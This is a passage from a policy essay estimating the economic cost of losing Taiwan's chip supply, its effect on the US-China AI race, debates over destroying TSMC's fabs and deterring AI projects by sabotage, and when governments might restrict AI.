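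The shortage has also held AI back much less than a cut-off would. The world's compute had been growing 3.3-fold a year, but grew 2.6-fold in the year to late 2026. Even if TSMC's caution caused the whole slowdown, AI would still have advanced at about 90% of its earlier pace, provided methods kept improving threefold a year.

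## What a cut-off would cost the world economy

Bloomberg Economics estimated in February 2026 that a war between China and the United States over Taiwan would cost the world about $10.6 trillion in its first year, or 9.6% of global GDP, and that a one-year blockade without a war would cost about $5.9 trillion, or 5.3%. Some other estimates for a blockade are less than half as large, probably because they count less of the damage to industries that depend on chips. None of the researchers estimated how much of the loss would come from AI.

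### How Bloomberg calculates the loss

Bloomberg Economics adds up the damage from missing chips, lost trade and falling markets. To estimate the damage from missing chips, it starts with the industries that use chips in their products: electronics, electrical equipment, machinery, cars, and other vehicles such as aircraft. These industries produce almost $6 trillion a year, or 5.3% of world GDP.

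Without Taiwan, the world would lose 62% of its capacity for the most advanced logic chips and 31% for less advanced ones. A war would make the shortage worse, because China would stop exporting chips and other countries would lose Taiwanese materials and packaging. Outside China, output would fall by 75% in advanced electronics and by 65% in the other chip-using industries. China would keep its own chips and face a 30% shortage.

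The economists then use input-output tables, which record how much each industry buys from every other. For example, if carmakers bought a tenth of the world's steel and built 30% fewer cars, steelmakers would lose 3% of their sales and buy less ore and electricity.

For the trade shock, the model assumes that a war stops trade between the United States and China, leads China and US allies to put 50% tariffs on each other's goods, and reduces the cargo handled by ports in China, Japan, South Korea and Southeast Asia. In a blockade, the United States and China put 50% tariffs on each other's goods, and China and US allies put 25% tariffs on each other's. If an industry loses both chips and export markets, the model counts only the larger loss, because a carmaker, for example, can't lose exports of cars it couldn't build.

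The economists estimate the financial shock with a statistical model of how economies respond when the VIX jumps. The VIX is an index of how much investors expect American share prices to swing. They assume a war would raise the index about as much as Russia's invasion of Ukraine did in 2022, which seems mild for a war between the world's two largest economies.

South Korea loses 23% of GDP in the war scenario, Japan 14.7%, China 11%, the European Union 10.9%, India 8%, the United States 6.6% and Britain 6.1%. The European Union probably loses more than the United States because cars and machinery are a larger part of its economy. Taiwan loses 40%, but Bloomberg based that number on other modern wars rather than its model. In a blockade, Taiwan loses 12.5%, China 8.9% and the United States 3.2%.

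These losses cover only the first year. If a war destroyed the fabs, the shortage could last for much of the two and a half to seven years that replacing TSMC might take. A loss that shrank steadily to nothing over five years would total about three times the first-year figure.

### Whether output would fall as fast as chip supply

Most of the result depends on the assumption that an industry with 30% fewer chips makes 30% less. Many chips are what supply-chain specialists call "golden screws", parts without which production stops. For example, a carmaker can't sell a car without the chip that controls its brakes, however cheap that chip is.

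A strict version of this idea would give much larger losses than Bloomberg's one-for-one rule. Suppose a product needs ten kinds of chip in equal numbers, and Taiwan makes 30% of the total. Losing Taiwan's chips would cut output by 30% if Taiwan made 30% of each kind, but would stop production entirely if it made all of three kinds and none of the other seven. Bloomberg calculates that if every chip-dependent industry stopped during a war, world GDP would fall by more than 15%.

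The one-for-one rule is also too crude for particular products. Taiwan supplies only about 18% of carmakers' chips, so the model's 30% fall in car production in a blockade may be too high. Its 60% fall for phones is probably too low. Bloomberg's own industry analysts think that in a war Apple could lose over 90% of its iPhone sales and world phone sales could fall by as much as 80%. They expect PC revenue to fall less, by 30% to 40%, because Intel makes most PC processors. The model's 62% is also a capacity figure, so it overstates what Samsung and Intel could supply.

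The chip shortage of 2021 is the best real evidence of what a cut-off would cost. Average European car production fell by around 13% that year, German production by nearly 20% and Italian production by over 25%, according to *The Global Economic Disruptions from a Taiwan Conflict*, a note by Rhodium Group, a research firm that specialises in China. The world made more chips in 2021 than in 2020, but too few of the kinds carmakers needed. A shortage of particular chips can therefore reduce production even when total chip output is rising.

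Given time, firms would adapt. They could use scarce chips in their most expensive products, redesign circuit boards around chips from other countries, or leave out features. Economists had a similar disagreement in 2022 about how well German industry could manage without Russian gas.

| How firms cope with a one-year blockade | Loss in chip-using industries, as a share of world GDP |
|---|---|
| Output falls half as much as chip supply | 0.8% to 1.6% |
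| Output falls as much as chip supply (Bloomberg's assumption) | 1.6% to 3.2% |
| All chip-using production stops | 5.3% |

The ranges depend on what share of these industries' output is advanced electronics, which would lose 60% of their chips, rather than other goods, which would lose about 30%. Losses among their suppliers and the effects of tariffs and falling markets would add to the total.

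Stocks of chips would help too. Businesses' inventories should last several weeks, according to *If China Attacks Taiwan* (Greitens, Cooper and colleagues, 2025), a collection published by the German Marshall Fund, a Washington research organisation. Six weeks' worth would cover a 60% shortage for ten weeks, or a 30% shortage for 20, if companies had the right chips in stock. Spread over a full year, the same stock would reduce a 60% shortage to about 48%.

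The one-for-one rule is therefore a reasonable middle estimate for a year. It could understate the losses in the months just after stocks ran out, before factories had found replacements, and overstate them later, at least for cars and machinery.

### Why other estimates differ

The lowest estimate of lost GDP comes from the Institute for Economics & Peace, an Australian think tank. In *Assessing the global economic ramifications of a Chinese blockade on Taiwan* (2023), it put the first-year cost of a blockade at $2.7 trillion, or 2.8% of world output. China would lose 7% of its GDP and Taiwan almost 40%, a combined $1.6 trillion. The rest of the world would lose $1.1 trillion, compared with roughly $4 trillion in Bloomberg's blockade scenario, assuming China's GDP is about $20 trillion.

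So the two studies disagree mostly about countries outside China and Taiwan. The Institute for Economics & Peace, which calls its estimate conservative, emphasises trade in computers and electrical equipment. It may have counted the lost trade but not assumed that factories elsewhere would close for lack of chips.

Its figure for Taiwan is more believable than Bloomberg's 12.5%, at least for a blockade that lasted a year. Gas and coal, nearly all of them imported, produce 86% of Taiwan's electricity, and Greitens and colleagues report that the island stores less than two weeks' supply of gas. But Taiwan's economy is so small that raising its loss to 40% would add only about 0.2 percentage points to the world's total loss.

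Rhodium Group estimated in 2022 that a blockade of Taiwan would put well over $2 trillion of economic activity at risk. About $1.6 trillion is revenue that electronics, computer and car companies could lose in a year. The rest is mainly $565 billion of Taiwan's other trade and $270 billion of trade with China that banks might refuse to finance. Rhodium says the total isn't an estimate of lost GDP. The total also leaves out sanctions, fighting and the effects on industries that use phones, computers and vehicles, such as delivery firms and online shops.

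Like Bloomberg, Rhodium assumes that losses rise in proportion to an industry's dependence on Taiwanese chips. Its lower total therefore doesn't mean that it expects firms to find substitutes more easily.

In 2022, the Semiconductor Industry Association commissioned a much gloomier report from McKinsey for its members. It stayed confidential until *The looming Taiwan chip disaster that Silicon Valley has long ignored*, a 2026 New York Times investigation by Mickle, described its contents. The report estimated that losing Taiwan's chips would reduce American output by 11%, or $2.5 trillion, and Chinese output by 16%, or $2.8 trillion. Together, these losses almost equal Bloomberg's figure for the whole world in a blockade.

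McKinsey's method isn't public, but it probably included more of the businesses that depend on products containing chips, which may explain the difference. McKinsey thought Taiwan made possible about $10 trillion of the world's GDP, while the industries Bloomberg started with produce about $6 trillion. McKinsey's estimate for China is close to the 16.7% that Bloomberg gave for a war in 2024, according to USIP's *Costly Conflict*.

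The industry had a reason to exaggerate, because Congress was then considering $50 billion in subsidies for American chipmaking. But many of the association's members preferred to keep buying from Taiwan, and the report made that look reckless. According to Mickle, the report found that many of the biggest American technology companies had enough chips to operate for several months, longer than other researchers expect stocks to last.

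| Source | Event | World | United States | China | Taiwan |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bloomberg Economics, 2026 | War | 9.6% | 6.6% | 11% | 40% |
| Bloomberg Economics, 2026 | Blockade | 5.3% | 3.2% | 8.9% | 12.5% |
| Institute for Economics & Peace, 2023 | Blockade | 2.8% | – | 7% | Almost 40% |
| McKinsey, 2022, as described by Mickle | Loss of Taiwan's chips | – | 11% | 16% | – |

### Separating the chips from the war

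Asia Business Daily's *If War Breaks Out, Korea's Economy Could Shrink 23%* breaks down Bloomberg's estimate for South Korea. Missing chips account for 15.5 percentage points of the 23% loss, trade for 6 and financial markets for 1.5. Chips cause about two-thirds of the damage there, but the share will differ in countries that make fewer electronics or lie farther from the fighting. Preventing the chip shortage would save less than the full 15.5 points, because the model leaves out trade losses in industries where the chip loss is larger, and some of those industries would still suffer the trade losses.

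The blockade estimate is a better guide than the war estimate to what losing Taiwan's chips would cost the world. Bloomberg attributes most of the blockade's 5.3% loss to the chip shortage and a smaller part to tariffs, so losing the chips alone would probably cost between 3% and 5% of world GDP. A year-long stoppage after an earthquake would cause the same chip losses without the tariffs. War adds 4.3 percentage points, but some of that also comes from chips, because fighting would interrupt production in other countries and China would stop exporting.

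The cost of sanctions is harder to isolate. In 2023 Rhodium and the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, estimated that full G7 economic sanctions on China would cost the world about $3 trillion (Magnier, *Sanctions against China in case of Taiwan war could exact US$3 trillion*). Subtracting this from $10.6 trillion would be a mistake because the losses overlap. A factory that has no chips can't lose the same output again when sanctions close its export markets. The sanctions figure may also measure economic activity at risk, as Rhodium's blockade estimate does, rather than lost GDP.

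Investors might do much of the damage before governments agreed on any sanctions. The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), another Washington think tank, asked fund managers, bankers and multinational companies how they would react to a series of crises over Taiwan. CSIS's *Scared Strait* concludes that if war broke out or seemed imminent, the market reaction would at first do far more harm than financial sanctions. Some hedge funds would start selling within hours of a collision between two fighter jets. Factories and trade would suffer more slowly, and probably only if there were a blockade, a battle or something similarly serious.

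Closing the Taiwan Strait would matter less than its traffic suggests. About $2.45 trillion of goods passed through it in 2022, according to CSIS's *Disruptions to Trade in the Taiwan Strait Would Severely Impact China's Economy*. But Greitens and colleagues point out ships bound for other countries could sail east of Taiwan at a small extra fuel cost. They also think a short quarantine would cost the rest of the world little, because businesses already use their inventories to get through typhoons.

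### How much of the loss would fall on AI

AI plays only a small part in Bloomberg's calculation, which uses trade data from 2022, before the rush for AI chips. Even in 2025 the main AI chips used only about 12% of the world's advanced logic, so most of the modelled damage comes from phones, computers, cars and machinery.

AI has become much more important to the economy since then. Storey reports in *Taiwan's two-speed AI economy* that Taiwan's GDP grew at an annual rate of 15% in the first quarter of 2026, with forecasts for the whole year as high as 10%. Much of that growth came from making equipment for AI data centres, and a cut-off would reverse it.

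Cloud companies would also spend less on new data centres, since they couldn't fill them. Each $100 billion of cancelled spending would reduce world GDP by about 0.1% before any knock-on effects. American GDP would fall by less than the cancelled amount, because GDP excludes imports and much of the equipment comes from Asia. Bloomberg's total already includes some of this loss, because it covers computer production, but the construction work and electrical equipment for AI data centres have grown a lot since 2022.

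The first empty data centres would probably appear three to six months into a cut-off, once companies had installed the chips already on their way. After a year, the world could have less than half the computing power it had expected. Companies would abandon many building projects but still owe interest on the money they had borrowed to start them. Power companies that had built new plants for these customers would lose revenue.

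Share prices could fall even if existing AI services kept running. The biggest American technology companies make up more than 30% of the S&P 500, the main index of large American companies, and TSMC's ten largest customers are together worth $14 trillion. If those ten lost 40% of their value, shareholders would be $5.6 trillion poorer. That loss can't be added to the $10.6 trillion, because a share price reflects profits expected over many years and GDP measures one year's production. But if shareholders cut their spending by three cents for each dollar lost, they would spend about $170 billion less a year, roughly half a percent of American GDP.

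Bloomberg acknowledges that a market crash and a slump in AI investment could make the American loss larger than its model shows. Investors don't seem to expect a war soon. In 2026 Taiwan's stock market became the fifth largest in the world, and *What a Taiwan war would mean* (Dobell 2026) attributes this to optimism about AI. If share prices reflect so little risk of war, a war would make them fall further.

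The AI services people already use would be less affected at first, though prices would rise and providers might limit how much each customer could use. Delays to future improvements could cost more. If AI would have added half a percent to world output each year, and a cut-off delayed those gains by a year, the world would produce about $550 billion less every year until AI caught up. Over ten years, the total would be close to Bloomberg's estimate of the loss from a blockade. Nobody knows whether AI will add that much, and the calculation leaves out any harm that slower development might prevent.

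### Deaths and other losses that GDP omits

GDP measures what an economy produces in a year, so it leaves out the destruction of what people built earlier. A bombed fab lowers GDP only through the chips it can no longer make. Producing weapons raises GDP, and Bloomberg notes that military spending could soften the fall in China's GDP. World totals also don't show what happens in poor countries. Rhodium expects that Sri Lanka, Pakistan and Laos would be among the countries hurt most if China stopped renewing its loans.

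The most serious omission is deaths. In the war scenario used by Greitens and colleagues, a Chinese invasion fails after several months and China loses about 100,000 troops. Taiwan suffers about 50,000 military and 50,000 civilian casualties. The United States loses 5,000 military personnel and 1,000 civilians, and Japan loses 1,000 military personnel and 500 civilians. The editor gave the researchers these numbers as shared assumptions, not forecasts, so that they could all study the same war. Casualties usually include the wounded, so the number of deaths would be lower than the total of about 207,000.

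CSIS's wargames of an invasion produced lower Chinese losses. In their base scenario, according to Responsible Statecraft (2023), China suffers about 7,000 casualties on land, a third of them killed, and loses another 15,000 soldiers at sea, half of whom die, for a total of nearly 10,000 deaths. The losses are lower partly because wargames usually cover the first weeks of a war, while the other scenario lasts for months. Air & Space Forces Magazine reports that the United States could take thousands of casualties in the CSIS games, which is consistent with the 6,000 American losses in the longer war.

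A blockade would probably kill people too. CSIS ran 26 wargames of one, and Taiwan News reports that both sides suffered casualties in every scenario. In five of the games, players were free to escalate, back down or negotiate. Most were reluctant to escalate, but the two sides' navies fired on each other and took losses in all five, according to Defense News' *A Chinese blockade could cripple Taiwan's electricity, war game warns* (2025). In *Lights Out?*, their summary of the games, Cancian and Heginbotham warn that a blockade could grow into a large-scale war. Bloomberg assumes no such escalation in its lower figure for a blockade.

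All these estimates also leave out nuclear weapons. Bloomberg assumes that neither side uses them or attacks the other's homeland, though it considers escalation a serious risk. The International Institute for Strategic Studies, a London think tank, warned in 2026 that even a limited nuclear exchange would be catastrophic for the region, as Dobell reports. A nuclear war could kill far more people than any published casualty figure suggests.

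## Which side would gain in AI, and whether the threat deters war

In Bloomberg Economics' war scenario, China loses a larger share of its GDP than the United States does. In AI, however, the United States might lose more, because it relies more on Taiwan's chips. Some analysts fear this gives China a reason to attack. Others hope to deter an attack by promising that China would never get the fabs intact.

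### Who would lead in AI after a cut-off

Powers-Riggs and Bresnick (2025) make the main case that China would gain in *Taiwan’s Silicon Shield Is Turning Into a Target*. They argue that America's narrow lead in AI depends largely on chips made in Taiwan, while American export controls already keep most of the best ones from China. China would therefore lose less if the supply stopped, and its developers could catch up or pull ahead while American companies waited for new chips. Sherry Hsiao, writing for the Council on Foreign Relations in September 2026, agrees that the AI race has increased Taiwan's importance more for Washington than for Beijing. OpenAI also relies on TSMC to make Jalapeño, its first custom chip.

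However, American companies would start with far more compute. If the chips sold by the end of 2025 were divided between countries in the same proportions as all the AI compute added since 2022, the United States had about 14 million H100-equivalents and China about 2 million. Huawei was then shipping roughly half a million a year. If the United States received no new chips and Huawei kept up that rate, American compute would fall from about seven times China's to about four times over three years.

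China could catch up with less compute than the United States has, because its models have trailed by only about seven months while using much less. That gap is equivalent to about a 3.8-fold difference in effective compute. If American compute stopped growing and methods improved equally fast in both countries, China would catch up once its compute had grown 3.8-fold. That would take more than ten years at Huawei's late-2025 rate of production, or about two and a half years if Huawei doubled its output every year.

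The United States would also have some new chips. At a tenth of the lower estimate of its output, TSMC's first Arizona fab would supply silicon for nearly 700,000 H100-equivalents a year, more than Huawei's half a million, if someone could package it. China would lose supplies too. TSMC makes the Nvidia chips that Washington still allows Chinese companies to buy, and in a shortage American companies would want all of them. Washington might also stop Chinese developers from renting chips in other countries.

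China would therefore gain only if the cut-off lasted for years, Chinese chipmaking grew very fast in the meantime, and few chips reached American developers from elsewhere. Fast growth is the least certain of these conditions. RAND thinks China could probably build fabs faster than the United States and its allies, but hasn't analysed how quickly China could copy Western machines or train the workers. The United States would keep its lead only if its data centres survived the conflict and its developers could still use them for research.

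Both calculations assume that nobody gets TSMC's Taiwanese output. In one version of RAND's exercise, Taiwan gives in to a Chinese quarantine and unifies with China peacefully. China then controls nearly all production of the world's most sophisticated chips, which RAND expected to change the global balance of power fundamentally. Several American strategists have proposed destroying the fabs so that China could not gain this control by force.

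### The proposal to destroy the fabs

The best-known version is by McKinney and Harris (2021), in *Broken Nest*. The title comes from a Chinese proverb that asks how eggs could stay whole under a broken nest. Their article appeared in the journal of the US Army War College and was the college's most downloaded paper that year. It recommends deterrence by punishment, which means persuading an attacker that victory would cost too much. Deterrence by denial, the alternative, means persuading the attacker that it would lose. The argument has five premises:

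1. The United States can no longer rely on denial. China could probably take Taiwan even if American forces intervened, and it may doubt that they would.
2. China's leaders weigh Taiwan against other goals, such as economic growth and stability at home.
3. China needs TSMC. It made only 6% of the chips it used in 2020, so losing TSMC would paralyse its high-tech industries during a war and damage them for years afterwards.
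4. Beijing would believe the threat. Taiwan could announce in advance that no enemy would get the fabs, arrange for their destruction to be automatic, and plan with Washington to evacuate the engineers.
5. Beijing can tolerate the present situation. Washington would have to make clear that it doesn't support Taiwanese independence, so that China wouldn't think waiting meant losing Taiwan for good.

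McKinney and Harris don't expect this threat to work by itself. They would combine it with economic sanctions, preparations for armed resistance in Taiwan, and a warning that Japan, South Korea and Australia might build nuclear weapons. They admit that their plan accepts that China might conquer Taiwan, and that it would mean destroying important Taiwanese infrastructure at great cost, but they think a war between China and the United States would be far worse.

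Their precedent is Sweden, which threatened during the Second World War to wreck its iron mines if Germany invaded. Germany never invaded, but it also had something to gain from leaving Sweden alone, because Sweden sold it iron ore for most of the war. China has less to gain from leaving TSMC alone, at least in AI chips, because of American export controls.

Robert O'Brien, Donald Trump's former national security adviser, made a similar proposal for a different reason. According to Semafor's *The U.S. would destroy Taiwan’s chip plants if China invades* (2023), he said in March 2023 that the United States and its allies would never let the factories fall into Chinese hands. He feared that China would become a kind of OPEC for chips and control the world economy. He compared destroying the factories to Britain's attack on the French fleet after France surrendered in 1940, which killed more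 than 1,000 sailors. McKinney and Harris hope that nobody has to carry out their threat, whereas O'Brien was describing what America would do if deterrence failed. He didn't say whether a plan existed.

Elbridge Colby wrote two months later that it would be "insane" to let China have TSMC intact. Trump later nominated him to run policy at the Pentagon, as reported in DatacenterDynamics' *Trump's Undersecretary of Defense for Policy repeatedly said TSMC fabs should be destroyed if China invades Taiwan*.

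### Why critics think the threat would fail

A common objection is that China doesn't want Taiwan for its chips. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Threatening to Destroy TSMC Is Unnecessary and Counterproductive* argues that Beijing would be just as determined to take Taiwan if it were a poor farming society, and that it would attack only after accepting the economic costs. Hsiao adds that the rule Chinese regulators are considering against foreign foundries would be an odd step for a government planning to seize one for its output.

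McKinney and Harris reply that Beijing has put up with Taiwan's separation for decades because it has other priorities. Mao Zedong told Henry Kissinger in 1975 that he wouldn't want Taiwan back just then, because it was full of counter-revolutionaries. Their reply has some merit, because a political motive explains why China wants Taiwan but doesn't show that China would accept any loss to get it.

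But the threat may add very little to that price. Bloomberg's estimate of China's losses in a war already assumes that Taiwan's chips stop arriving. Destroying the fabs deliberately would mostly make the loss last longer, and ordinary fighting might do that anyway. The threat would matter most if Chinese leaders expected a quick victory that left the fabs nearly undamaged. A Chinese analyst with navy contacts told McKinney and Harris that China's forces aimed to succeed within 14 hours and expected American and Japanese forces to need 24 hours to respond.

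Even undamaged fabs might be of little use to an occupier. Chen Ming-tong, then head of Taiwan's National Security Bureau, said in 2022 that the golden hen wouldn't lay golden eggs if China captured it. Michael Turton, a columnist for the Taipei Times, argues in The National Interest's *In a Cross-Strait Scenario, Taiwan’s Semiconductors are Irrelevant* that war would interrupt power, water and foreign supplies, idle machines would need cleaning or rebuilding, and many of the skilled staff would leave. The Council on Foreign Relations points out that the United States could also forbid its toolmakers to supply parts and service.

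McKinney's answer, in a later article that Turton quotes, is that China could get through the disruption, learn from the captured EUV machines and eventually make its own advanced chips. Turton's objections are persuasive about the first years of an occupation, when the fabs would lack parts and people, but they apply less to what Chinese engineers could learn from the machines over a decade.

Withholding parts would also hurt the United States, because it would lose the chips. In RAND's exercise, when China gained control of TSMC peacefully, participants from government wanted strong action. Participants from industry were more worried that Washington would cut them off from the fabs, and they saw little choice but to keep buying from the new owners. China might therefore doubt a threat to shut the fabs by embargo, just as it might doubt a threat to blow them up.

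The proposal also has drawbacks before any war begins. In February 2023, Chinese state media spoke of an American "plan for the destruction of Taiwan", and China's foreign minister repeated the phrase the next month. The Council on Foreign Relations thinks such talk helps Beijing portray America as an untrustworthy partner and could weaken Taiwan's will to resist. *Can America Prevent a Chinese Invasion of Taiwan?*, a reply to McKinney and Harris in The National Interest, notes that Taiwan's military needs advanced chips for its missiles and argues for a chip embargo on China instead.

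Taiwan's cooperation is doubtful as well. Its government has said that its armed forces wouldn't let the United States destroy the fabs (DeCamp, 2023, *Taiwan Says Its Military Won’t Let the US Blow Up Semiconductor Factories*). If Taiwan had to carry out the threat itself, the threat would already have failed to prevent the invasion. Its leaders would be wrecking the island's most valuable industry to punish China, and its own people would have to live with the result. An automatic mechanism would take the choice away from Taiwan's leaders, but it could also destroy the fabs by mistake.

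### Whether the silicon shield still protects Taiwan

People use the phrase "silicon shield" to mean either that China won't attack Taiwan because it needs Taiwan's chips, or that the United States will defend Taiwan because it needs the chips.

Export controls have weakened the claim about China. *The Chain of Peace* (Pham and Scholten, 2026) cites the political scientist Dale Copeland's theory that dependence on trade discourages war only while leaders expect the trade to continue. China can no longer expect to buy TSMC's best AI chips, but it would still lose a great deal outside AI. According to Mickle, the Semiconductor Industry Association's confidential 2022 report estimated that losing Taiwan's chips would cost China 16% of its output.

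Pham and Scholten think the companies that supply TSMC protect Taiwan more than TSMC does. If TSMC could make leading-edge chips with Taiwanese inputs alone, China could capture the fabs, run them and jump to the technological frontier. But TSMC depends on Dutch lithography machines, Japanese chemicals and American design software. This dependence removes one possible motive for an invasion, but it doesn't protect Taiwan from a government that mainly wants to stop the chips from reaching America.

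The claim about the United States has grown stronger in one way, because AI now drives so much of the American economy. Goldstein (2026) considers this dangerous in *Don't let Taiwan's silicon shield become a US silicon trap*. He warns that TSMC's Arizona investment may come to look like a large bribe for American protection, and he doesn't think the fabs in Taiwan could justify war with a nuclear power.

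RAND's exercise suggests that dependence could also make America less willing to help Taiwan. In its other version, Taiwan resists the quarantine and the supply of its best chips almost disappears. The exercise ruled out military action, so the United States had to choose between supporting Taiwan through an economic depression and abandoning it so that chip shipments could resume under Chinese control. RAND concluded that moving some production out of Taiwan would make America and its allies more willing to support it. People who believe in the shield expect the opposite. A single exercise without a military option can't settle the question, but it does show that a country can need Taiwan's chips without being ready to fight for Taiwan.

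Powers-Riggs and Bresnick go further and argue that the shield could become a target. If Chinese leaders thought the United States was about to gain a decisive advantage from AI, they might attack partly to stop the flow of chips. For this to be a good reason to attack, they would have to believe several things:

- AI will soon bring a lasting military or economic advantage.
- China can't keep up by other means.
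- Losing new chips would stop American developers in time.
- The likely gain is worth the risk of a war with the United States.

Powers-Riggs and Bresnick themselves doubt that China's leaders hold the first belief. China seems more interested in applying AI to robotics and other industries than in racing to match human intelligence, and its leaders may see the American predictions as hype. Powers-Riggs and Bresnick also expect politics to matter more than AI in any decision about Taiwan. A weak economy and doubts about the army's readiness give Beijing further reasons for caution.

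The third belief looks weakest when China's motive is strongest. If American developers were a few months from a breakthrough, they could probably reach it with the chips they had and those already on their way. A cut-off would do more damage if the breakthrough were several years away and needed far more compute, but China would then have less reason to hurry.

### Whether new American fabs make an early attack more tempting

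Powers-Riggs and Bresnick argue that once the United States can make enough of its own chips, China will gain less by cutting off supply from Taiwan. If China wants this leverage, American efforts to move chipmaking home therefore give it a reason to act before the new plants are ready. They don't expect the United States to gain any meaningful independence from Taiwan before 2030. China's leaders also face several political dates before then: Xi Jinping has told the army to be ready to invade by 2027, the Communist Party holds a congress late that year, and Taiwan and the United States both elect presidents in 2028.

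The window is closing slowly, which weakens the argument. Jacobs writes in *Washington tells Silicon Valley the Taiwan chip risk is no longer theoretical* that projects now under way should raise American chip capacity by about half by 2030, but that the country would still make only about 10% of the world's chips. That figure covers chips of every kind, and advanced packaging in Arizona could reduce the danger to AI sooner. Even so, China would lose its leverage gradually, so it would have no obvious deadline.

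Waiting also has advantages for Beijing. McKinney and Harris expect an invasion to harm China less as its forces modernise, and each year gives Chinese companies more time to build up their own chip production. Beijing may also still hope that Taiwan will one day accept unification without a war. An early attack makes sense only if China values the chance to slow American AI more than these advantages. The latest public assessment by US intelligence agencies, quoted in The Straits Times' *The chips chokehold that could end the AI investment boom*, is that China's leaders do not currently plan to invade in 2027 and have no fixed timetable for unification.

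### Deterring AI projects by threatening sabotage

Some strategists propose using deterrence against AI projects themselves. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) is by Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, founder of the data company Scale AI. It warns that if one country alone built superintelligence, meaning AI far better than people at nearly all mental work, that country might be able to overpower every rival. Rivals would therefore threaten to sabotage the project before it succeeded, and fear of sabotage would restrain each side. The paper calls this mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), after the mutual assured destruction that is thought to keep nuclear powers from attacking one another.

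Chip supplies are one possible target. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, say powerful states could block the supply chains for the best AI hardware for months or years. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) lists destroying those supply chains among the more extreme steps in a possible escalation.

Cutting off Taiwan would be a clumsy way to stop a particular project. The project would keep its existing chips, while China and countries that had nothing to do with the project would suffer economic damage. It would also work slowly. Hendrycks and Khoja want states to object most strongly when AI systems start doing all of a developer's AI research, a stage that, in most forecasts, leads to superintelligence within months or years. A chip shortage that began then might come too late to matter.

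In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford and Delaney find that mutual sabotage lacks most of the conditions that make nuclear deterrence stable. Hendrycks and Khoja answer many of their points.

| Condition | Nuclear weapons | Wildeford and Delaney on AI | The reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| A clear line | A nuclear launch | AI improves gradually, so no single step obviously calls for a response | Fully automated AI research is a usable line, and vague lines can also deter |
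| Warning | States can see an attack coming | Projects may be secret and their abilities hard to judge | Any AI race has this problem, and inspections could reduce it |
| Knowing who attacked | Usually clear | Often unclear | The risk of sabotage can deter even if nobody knows who would do it |
| A response that works | Almost certain | Uncertain, because a project might recover or move | Today's large AI projects are vulnerable |

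The reply is convincing about identifying the attacker, since MAIM relies on stopping a project early rather than retaliating afterwards. It is less convincing about warning. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that governments would find it harder to observe a rival's progress than *Superintelligence Strategy* assumes. Inspections would help, but rivals would have to trust each other enough to agree to them.

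*Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, a RAND paper by Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025), raises another objection. A country loses its project whether it gives it up or a rival sabotages it, so it may as well carry on and hope to succeed. Suppose success is worth *W*, sabotage has probability *p*, and being sabotaged does extra harm *C* beyond the loss of the project. Carrying on is the better choice if (1 − *p*)*W* is greater than *pC*. If *C* is zero, this holds whenever there is any chance of success. Even if sabotage is 90% likely, *C* must exceed a ninth of *W* before giving up becomes better.

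Hendrycks and Khoja answer that the threat would still impose costs, because a country determined to continue would have to spend heavily to protect its project. They add that its refusal to negotiate would justify stronger action by its rivals. This raises *C*, but partly by making a wider conflict more likely, which is what the critics fear.

Wildeford and Delaney point out that in 2018 the United States said it might answer a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with nuclear weapons. China might then prefer risking American dominance to risking nuclear war, and its threat of sabotage would no longer be credible. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, by one of the RAND critics, also says the threat isn't credible, because neither country has adequate non-nuclear means of carrying it out. *The jackpot jinx or why superintelligence strategy is wrong* argues that MAIM never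 reaches a stable equilibrium, in which no country could do better by changing only its own policy, and that the uncertainty would encourage miscalculation.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that building superintelligence would create most of these dangers with or without MAIM. They want governments to discuss their limits in advance, start with mild responses, and avoid protecting AI projects so heavily that rivals take it as a serious escalation. But a government that expects sabotage has a strong reason to protect its projects. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) presents deterrence as a way to slow a race, but warns that better defences could create a dangerously unstable situation in which states can threaten only missile strikes.

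## Restrict early or wait: the arguments on each side

Governments could also slow AI without sabotage or a blockade by agreeing to limit it, but they would have to decide when. Acting early disrupts fewer businesses and makes the limit easier to enforce, though it may prove unnecessary or target the wrong thing. If governments wait, they will have better evidence, but much of the economy may by then depend on whatever the limit forbids.

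### Why control gets harder with time

In *The social control of technology*, Collingridge (1980) described what is now called the Collingridge dilemma. To prevent harm from a technology, people must both know about the harm and be able to change the technology, which is seldom possible. A new technology is easier to change because few people depend on it, but its effects are hard to foresee. Once the effects are plain, "change has become expensive, difficult and time consuming" (quoted in Edge's *What Is Your Favorite Deep, Elegant, or Beautiful Explanation?*, 2012).

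Collingridge doubted that anyone could get much better at predicting social effects, so he wanted societies to keep technologies easy to change after they had spread. People often cite his dilemma as a reason to regulate early instead. He thought mature technologies were hard to change because of entrenchment, competition, long lead times and scale. AI hardware has all of these. Fabs take years to build, the largest data centres are enormous, and no company or country wants to hold back while its rivals continue.

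In *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* (1983), the economist W. Brian Arthur modeled how a technology can become hard to displace even if it isn't the best one. In his model, buyers arrive one at a time and choose between technologies A and B. Half naturally prefer A and half prefer B, but each technology becomes more valuable as more people adopt it, because users gain experience and makers improve the product.

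Suppose a buyer's natural preference is worth 10 and each earlier adopter of a technology adds 1 to its value. At first all buyers follow their own taste, and the lead moves back and forth at random. But once A is more than 10 adopters ahead, every later buyer chooses A, including those who naturally prefer B. On average, one technology gets that far ahead after about 120 purchases.

In the same example, delay makes changing course more expensive. The subsidy needed to win back B's natural supporters rises from just over 1 per buyer when A is 11 adopters ahead to just over 90 when A is 100 ahead. Arthur (1989), in *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events*, concludes that ordinary taxes and subsidies can't easily move a market in this position, and that lock-in can get worse if buyers try to guess which technology others will choose.

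Arthur's model describes competition between technologies that do the same job, such as the steam, electric and petrol engines that competed to power early cars. It therefore fits the choice between kinds of AI better than the choice of whether to build very powerful AI at all. Lock-in is a problem only if people would be better off leaving the technology. The model also gives early regulators a reason to be careful, because a small early push could lock a market into the worse technology.

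Lock-in to AI itself would have several causes. One is that companies that have borrowed money to build data centres would still owe it if a government stopped them from using the buildings as planned. Chips add less to this lock-in than they seem to, because a company could run down much of its investment within a few years by not replacing them, but power plants and buildings last longer.

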